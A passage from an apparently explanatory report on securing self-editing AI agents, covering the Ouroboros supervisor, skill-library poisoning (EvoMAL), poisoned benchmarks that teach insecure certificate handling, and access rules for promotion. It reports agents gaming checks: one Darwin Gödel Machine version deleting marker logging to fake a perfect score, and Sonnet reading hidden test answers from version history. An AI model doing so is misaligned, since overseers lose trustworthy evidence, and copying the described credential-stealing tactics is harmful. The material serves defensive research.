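If these protections fail, the user has to restore everything that could have carried the change. Clearing the conversation won't remove a hook, and replacing the model won't correct a poisoned memory. Matsuoka lists what each part of the system needs:

| Part of the system | How to restore it |
|---|---|
| Current conversation | Clear it and quarantine the document or message that carried the attack |
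| Memory and stored documents | Rebuild them from records whose origin is known |
| Startup instructions and policies | Restore a signed copy from outside the agent's reach |
| Skills, plugins, hooks and packages | Uninstall them, rebuild the software that runs them, and replace every credential they could reach |
| Model | Replace it with a known good version |
| Permissions and protected systems | Revoke and reissue access, then check the systems for damage |

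The clean copy must have been made before the attack and stored where the agent couldn't alter it. Otherwise, restoring it may bring the attack back. Finding such a copy is difficult if an attacker's instruction stayed inactive for months, because recent backups will contain it too. A rollback also requires someone to notice that something is wrong, which may be one reason SeClaw's snapshots did so little in the tests.

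The order of cleanup steps after an infection can matter. Some Mini Shai-Hulud infections left a monitor that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the user revoked the token, the monitor deleted the user's home directory. Snyk therefore told victims to disable the monitor and remove the entries in their editor and agent settings before replacing any credentials, which is normally one of the first steps after a theft.

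### Ouroboros: an agent that rewrites its core

Some developers want an agent to change itself, so they can't make all its files read-only. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core program. Each accepted change becomes part of the software that runs its later tasks. The agent can also start work on an improvement without a person asking it to.

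A separate program, the supervisor, starts Ouroboros and can stop it. When the operator sends the emergency stop command, the supervisor handles it before the agent processes the message, and ends all the agent's processes. The spending limit is also outside the agent, which can't raise it with its ordinary tools. The operator uses a private channel to assign tasks, set the budget and control which models the agent uses. Model choice needs protection because switching providers might be enough to give the agent a model that refuses fewer requests.

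Changes to the agent's own code go through a review:

1. Automatic checks run on the proposed change.
2. The system takes a fingerprint of the change.
3. Several language models review it, with the agent's written principles as the standard.
4. The system checks the fingerprint again and cancels the change if anything has altered since the review began.

The second fingerprint prevents an agent from getting approval for one change and then saving another. The files that contain the agent's governing principles have extra protection against ordinary write tools. The owner sets how strict the controls are. The strictest mode blocks all edits to the agent's own code, while the most permissive allows edits even to protected files if they pass review. The owner can also choose a cheaper review that covers only the proposed change, not how it fits into the rest of the program.

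Razzhigaev and colleagues ran one instance, called Hope, for 161 days up to August 6, 2026. Hope communicated with about 3,600 people through channels such as email, voice calls and Discord. These people could suggest changes, but public messages could not directly trigger the tools for running shell commands, restarting the agent or saving code. Hope made 1,085 changes to itself. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempted changes, which shows that the review was not a formality, but the paper doesn't separate dangerous changes from ordinary bugs.

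One change shows how hard it is to separate an agent from its controls. Hope's reviews of its own code had been failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. Hope traced the fault and rewrote the part of the program that selects which code the reviewer sees. The repair was useful and kept the most widely connected files in the review, but a similar change could hide a dangerous file from later reviews. Reviewers who looked only at that change would have to recognize its effect on every review that followed. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots.

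Razzhigaev and colleagues found no recorded case in which Hope resisted a shutdown. In one episode, nearly all of Hope's unsaved work was deleted, and its existing rescue mechanism activated before the operator reset the system. They take this as a reason to keep the power to stop or restore the agent in the supervisor, because the agent's own recovery features can change as it develops.

The absence of resistance is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from one instance and the paper doesn't report how often anyone tried to shut Hope down. It also doesn't report any test in which attackers tried to get past the supervisor or the spending limit. In some earlier benchmark runs, Ouroboros had access to the operator's home directory and could leave files on the real desktop. The developers have since changed where it stores its files, but they say complete isolation still requires a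 stronger sandbox. Without one, a script might still be able to change files that a guard stops the agent's ordinary write tools from changing.

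## Agents that write their own tools and new versions of themselves

Ouroboros is one of a growing number of agents designed to change over time. Some agents write small tools while they work and save them for later tasks. Others edit their own program, test the result and build on the versions that do well. These agents usually leave their language model unchanged and modify the harness around it, including the tools, the prompts and the code that connects them.

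*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes an agent makes to itself from ordinary coding work. An agent that repairs a customer's website changes only the website, but if it also saves its repair method as a tool, it has changed itself, and the tool will affect its work on other websites. A passing test shows that the repair worked on the first website, but not that the saved method is safe to use elsewhere.

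### Storing tools for later tasks

An agent that builds up its own tools keeps them in a library and repeats the same loop for each task:

1. The harness searches the library for tools whose descriptions resemble the task.
2. It puts the closest matches into the model's context.
3. The agent calls one of them or writes a new tool, often using a retrieved one as a template.
4. The harness saves the new tool, so the next search can find it.

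Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, introduced this design, and coding agents later adopted it. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools even sooner, while still working on a software problem. Zhou and colleagues note that adopting changes early uses fresh feedback but may rely on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader testing.

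Outside material enters this loop in step 2 if the library accepts contributions from strangers, as many do. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 in public marketplaces.

### Editing and testing a new version

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a shell and a file editor, and repeats four steps:

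1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The system tests the new version on the benchmark and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

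The archive also keeps mediocre versions, because a later improvement may build on one of them. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent.

Each new version of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is based on the best version so far. A committee of language models reviews every proposed change.

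In both of these systems, people designed the procedure for finding improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure too, and its agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their scores. The researchers then applied the evolved procedures to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to math problems. The best graders these procedures produced reached a median score of about 0.62, while those from the original procedure stayed at zero. A corrupted procedure might carry over to new jobs just as easily.

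Outside material enters these systems through the benchmark. An agent reads the tasks, the code that comes with them and the error messages from failed tests, then uses them to design its next version. An attacker who controls the tests can influence that version without writing any instructions.

### Why approving one version doesn't approve the next

A security team might examine every file of a self-editing agent and find nothing wrong. The next version then combines those files with new code that the model wrote after reading a benchmark. The team has not examined the new code and may not have examined the benchmark. Checking the agent against a fingerprint of the approved files will detect the change, but it will flag every new version because the agent is designed to edit itself.

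The loop's own tests can't replace the team, because they measure only what someone thought to score. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides an example that involved no attacker. Its language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that avoided this, so they had the harness put special markers around real tool calls in the log. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the checker flagged it as a fake call.

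One version earned a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, although the agent had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more frequent when agents could see it. But hiding the checker wasn't enough, because the agent could still edit the logging code that the checker relied on.

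### EvoMAL: harmful code that an agent copies into its own tools

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues studied an attack on the tool-writing loop in which the attacker only has to publish a few skills. Each skill contains a useful function, such as one that runs a project's tests, along with code that steals credentials. The attacker surrounds the harmful code with what looks like standard housekeeping code and adds a comment that every tool needs it. The agent reads the skill as an example, copies the harmful part into a new tool of its own, saves the tool and runs it, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the planted skill.

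The researchers placed eight such malicious skills in a library with 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 software tasks each. The harness showed the agent the five closest matches as text, but the agent could not call them. The models copied the harmful code into new tools on 20.3–41.8% of tasks. Nearly all the copies ran and sent out credentials, which were fake and went only to a server on the same machine. By the end, the libraries contained 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted.

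The rate is the product of two others:

share of tasks with a planted skill in context × share of those on which the model copies it

The search put a planted skill in context on 78.4% of tasks for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied it on 53.3% of those tasks (41.8% of all tasks), and GPT-OSS copied it on 25.9% (20.3% of all tasks). Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the housekeeping wrapper, DeepSeek copied the harmful code much less often, but still did so on 11.1% of tasks.

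Wu and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to call for tools like the planted ones. On all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. An attacker can also target one kind of task by rewriting the skills' descriptions, which raised Qwen3's rate to 86.7% on a group of only 15 tasks. The main test did not include the strongest commercial models, which might copy less.

The researchers tested whether removing the planted skills would end the infection. They ran the loop for several more rounds, withdrawing the attacker's skills after the first round and replacing half the library with newly written tools each time.

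| Model | Tasks with a harmful copy, main test | Change by round five, after removal of the planted skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | Fell by 98% |
| Devstral | 37.3% | Fell by 8% |
| Qwen3 | 36.6% | Nearly doubled, to 68% |
| Gemma 4 | 23.5% | Rose by 19%, to 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20.3% | Fell by half |
| MiniMax | 20.3% | Fell by 97% |

DeepSeek copied the most in the main test, yet its infection almost disappeared. Wu and colleagues explain this with a model of spread similar to Matsuoka's. The average number of new infected tools that each infected tool produces per round is

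ρ = *c* · *q* · φ

Here *c* is the chance that the agent copies the harmful code after reading the tool, *q* is the number of tasks per round for which the search retrieves the tool, and φ is the share of new tools that stay in the library. The infection tends to grow only if this number is above 1. DeepSeek wrote specialized tools that the search rarely retrieved again, while Qwen3 wrote general ones that the search kept retrieving for unrelated tasks.

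The formula helps explain what an infection needs, but it predicts poorly. It predicted a growth factor of 7.33 per round for Qwen3, but the observed factor was 1.15. It also wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would spread.

Ordinary scanning did little to stop the copies. A blocklist of every planted skill's name caught none of the copies, because the agent gave them new names. A code scanner caught 85%, but only 7% after a change to one line of the harmful code. It also flagged 19% of the agent's harmless tools. A filter that rejected suspicious tools before they were saved kept the library clean, but the agent had already run the tools by then, and the harmful code had sent out credentials on 49 of the 153 tasks.

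### An added instruction and a signed quarantine

Wu and colleagues propose two defences. The first is a short addition to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It warns the agent that a retrieved skill may have been tampered with if it contains code described as mandatory, and tells the agent to write only what the task needs.

This instruction reduced the copying rate to 1.8% or less for all six models in the main test and on a second benchmark, and no credentials leaked. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. Rewording the attack didn't help much. But the instruction has to be specific. A general warning to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 30%.

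The instruction appears to interfere little with ordinary work. Agents reused harmless code from the library less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points, and no model finished significantly fewer tasks. But a task counted as finished if the agent submitted a solution within 15 steps, even if it was wrong. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew the instruction's exact wording and could optimize against it. They describe the instruction as a soft control that depends on the model.

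The other defence doesn't depend on the model. It splits the library into a section the agent can search and a quarantine section that the search ignores. The searchable section holds only entries that a curator has approved and signed, and the agent has no access to the signing key. The agent's own new tools go into quarantine. Because the library's contents shape what the agent writes next, this defence in effect treats the library as a set of control files and stops the agent from writing to the part it reads.

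Wu and colleagues prove that an infected tool in quarantine has a negligible chance of reaching a later task. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that the tool's text can't reach the model another way, such as through an error message. The proof doesn't rule out a first infection. If the curator mistakenly approves a planted skill, the agent can still copy it and run the copy on any task that retrieves it, but the copies can't spread further.

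Quarantine suspends the ability the agent was built for, because the agent can't retrieve its own tools or learn from them until the curator has reviewed them. Once the curator starts approving tools, the protection is only as good as the reviews. A developer could reasonably use the instruction everywhere and add quarantine where a stolen credential would do serious damage.

### Teaching an agent bad habits with poisoned tests

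In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno attacked the self-editing loop in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. Their attacker supplies a benchmark but can't directly modify the agent or its model. The attacker wants the agent to later write insecure code when people make ordinary requests.

Each of the main benchmark's five tasks asks for a function that fetches a web page over HTTPS. An HTTPS server presents a certificate to prove its identity. A program that skips the certificate check still works, but someone between it and the server can impersonate the server. The poisoned test servers present certificates that no recognized authority has issued, so a program that checks them properly fails the test. The tasks look harmless because skipping the check can be legitimate when connecting to a company's internal test server.

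The researchers ran three systems on this benchmark, then gave the resulting agents ten ordinary web-fetching tasks, three times each. None of these tasks required skipping the check.

| System | Model | Insecure solutions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 |
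| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 |

Agents that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions. The successfully poisoned agents also skipped the check in tasks where the web connection was a minor detail, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. They did so in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts.

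Roesner and Kohno have not shown that their attack works on the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its prompt tells agents to propose general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the system never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. They therefore changed the prompt to encourage tools that supply reusable code, which their attacker could not have done. They needed no such change for SICA or Hyperagents, whose prompts are more open-ended.

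Two of the three models resisted even the altered prompt. One gpt-oss run produced an insecure tool, but the agent never used it. Sonnet looked for safer ways to handle the certificates or made skipping the check optional. This caution is a disadvantage in a loop that favours high scores, because it meant Sonnet passed at most 40% of the poisoned tests.

The researchers also had little success with a hidden backdoor, and they dropped a benchmark that taught agents to leave out an access check. The attack worked best when the model already knew the insecure shortcut, the tests forced it to use the shortcut, and the resulting flaw was invisible in normal use.

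These conditions led to a second successful attack, on web tokens, which carry digital signatures to show they are not forged. The poisoned agents failed to check the signature in 43 of 48 solutions with the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA. The original agents always checked it.

The study involved few runs, and Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. Every task in each poisoned benchmark also taught the same flaw. An attacker would probably want to hide a few such tasks among hundreds of ordinary ones, and nobody knows whether that would work.

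### The review committee and the attempts to undo the damage

In the Qwen runs, all three reviewers on SICA's review committee endorsed skipping the certificate check everywhere, although the committee should have been an obstacle to such a change. They raised concerns about complexity and testing but treated the change itself as a way to improve the score.

In the Sonnet run, the agent itself called the new behavior a "security anti-pattern" and proposed skipping the check only when necessary. The committee asked it to simplify its guidance, and the insecure instruction remained in the final version.

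Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto anything insecure. In the first round, it approved the change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail the tests, and half the later solutions were insecure. In the next round, it objected, and all the solutions were safe. Its objections might work more reliably if the harness treated them as vetoes regardless of the score.

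The researchers also tried to fix poisoned agents by letting them evolve further on other benchmarks. After this further evolution, the number of insecure solutions out of 30 was as shown in the table.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark, plus one certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
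| Tasks that penalize this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks did not help, because an agent that skips the check passes them too. The certificate task in the security benchmark did not mention HTTPS, so it often failed to trigger the habit it was meant to penalize. Only the benchmark written with full knowledge of the poison helped, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a conditional version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

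A defender would need to know what the attacker had taught the agent to write that last benchmark. Restoring a version from before the poisoned tests would be more dependable, provided someone can tell when the poisoning began.

### Thompson's compiler

Roesner and Kohno took their title from a lecture the computer scientist Ken Thompson gave in 1984. A compiler turns the source code people write into a program a computer can run, and compilers are themselves programs that other compilers produced. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. It inserts a backdoor when it compiles the program that checks passwords, and it inserts both additions when it compiles a new compiler.

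The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but if they compile it with the infected compiler, they get another infected compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

A self-editing agent resembles Thompson's compiler because each version produces the next, so a corrupted version may produce a corrupted successor even from clean material. But the flaw in Roesner and Kohno's experiments survived because nothing in the loop removed it, not because the agents restored it. EvoMAL is closer to Thompson's attack, since infected tools lead the agent to write more infected tools.

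The agents' corruption is also easier to find than Thompson's backdoor, which existed only in the compiled program. The poisoned agents had plain instructions or readable code for skipping the check. Roesner and Kohno say existing security scanners could easily spot this, though they expect attackers to develop subtler versions. But Roesner and Kohno's attack was easier to carry out than Thompson's, because the attacker only had to publish a benchmark instead of altering a compiler.

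### What narrow access limits

Least privilege would have reduced the harm in the EvoMAL experiments without stopping the infection. If an agent's tools run in a sandbox with no credentials and no network connection, the harmful code can't steal credentials or send data out. But the agent still copies that code into new tools, and the infected library becomes dangerous again if someone later connects it to a real account.

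Least privilege helps even less against the poisoned benchmark, because an agent that writes insecure web code uses only the access it needs for its job. The harm occurs later, on the computer of whoever runs the code, where the agent's sandbox offers no protection.

However, limiting an agent's access can help protect the selection process. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno noticed that Sonnet 4.5 was cheating in Hyperagents. The harness had removed the hidden tests and reference answers from the working folder, but Sonnet retrieved them from the project's version history. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. Hyperagents' developers confirmed the problem and that deleting the history from the agent's container fixes it. An agent that can read the answers can earn a high score without being any better, and the loop will then build new versions from that agent.

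*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent self-editing system that ran under strict isolation. The system improves an agent by comparing the agent's attempts at several tasks, or by comparing its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line of descent. The best agent solved about 93% of a set of coding tasks, up from 51% at the start. All editing and testing took place in isolated containers with no network access, and the agents could read the host's shared folders but not write to them.

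Liu and colleagues warn that a mistaken or malicious edit can persist in later versions. They call for a new safety review before such an agent gets access to production systems, outside services or storage beyond its container. They did not audit the evolved agents for security. They also found that an agent evolved with one model worked well with another, so replacing the model might not remove bad behavior either.

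### A rule for promoting new versions

People build these agents to use them, so at some point a version has to leave the sandbox. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a version that the agent proposes from one that the system adopts. A similar distinction can govern access. Let *G*(*v*) be the access that version *v* has, and let *A*(*v*) be the access that an authority outside the loop has approved for that exact version. The rule for promotion is

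*G*(*v*) ⊆ *A*(*v*) for every version *v*

*A*(*v*) contains only the test sandbox if nobody has reviewed version *v*. A new version therefore doesn't inherit its parent's passwords or network connections, however well it scores. The authority can be a person or a separate program with fixed rules, as long as no version of the agent can change its decisions. The signed quarantine applies the same idea to individual tools.

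The authority also needs evidence that the agent can't alter. A separate program should record the tool calls, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers show. The final tests should be ones the loop has never used, since a poisoned agent will score full marks on a poisoned benchmark.

In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agents could not change how the system scored them or selected which ones to build on. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed partly for safety, but also report early experiments in which agents improved the selection method. Letting agents change that method may be acceptable inside a sandbox, since being selected gives an agent no new access. Control over the scoring would be more dangerous if the authority relied on the scores, because an agent could then produce the evidence for its own promotion.

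The rule doesn't have to slow the search much. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in about two weeks, and its developers could have reviewed only the one they wanted to use. The rule is harder to apply to tool libraries, because an agent may write a new tool for every task and need it for the next one. A developer could let unreviewed tools run in a sandbox without credentials and send only the most useful ones for approval.

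A version that skips certificate checks could pass a review that considers only access, because it needs no new permissions. Reviewers therefore have to examine what the agent produces, and its users should treat the code it writes as untrusted even after promotion.
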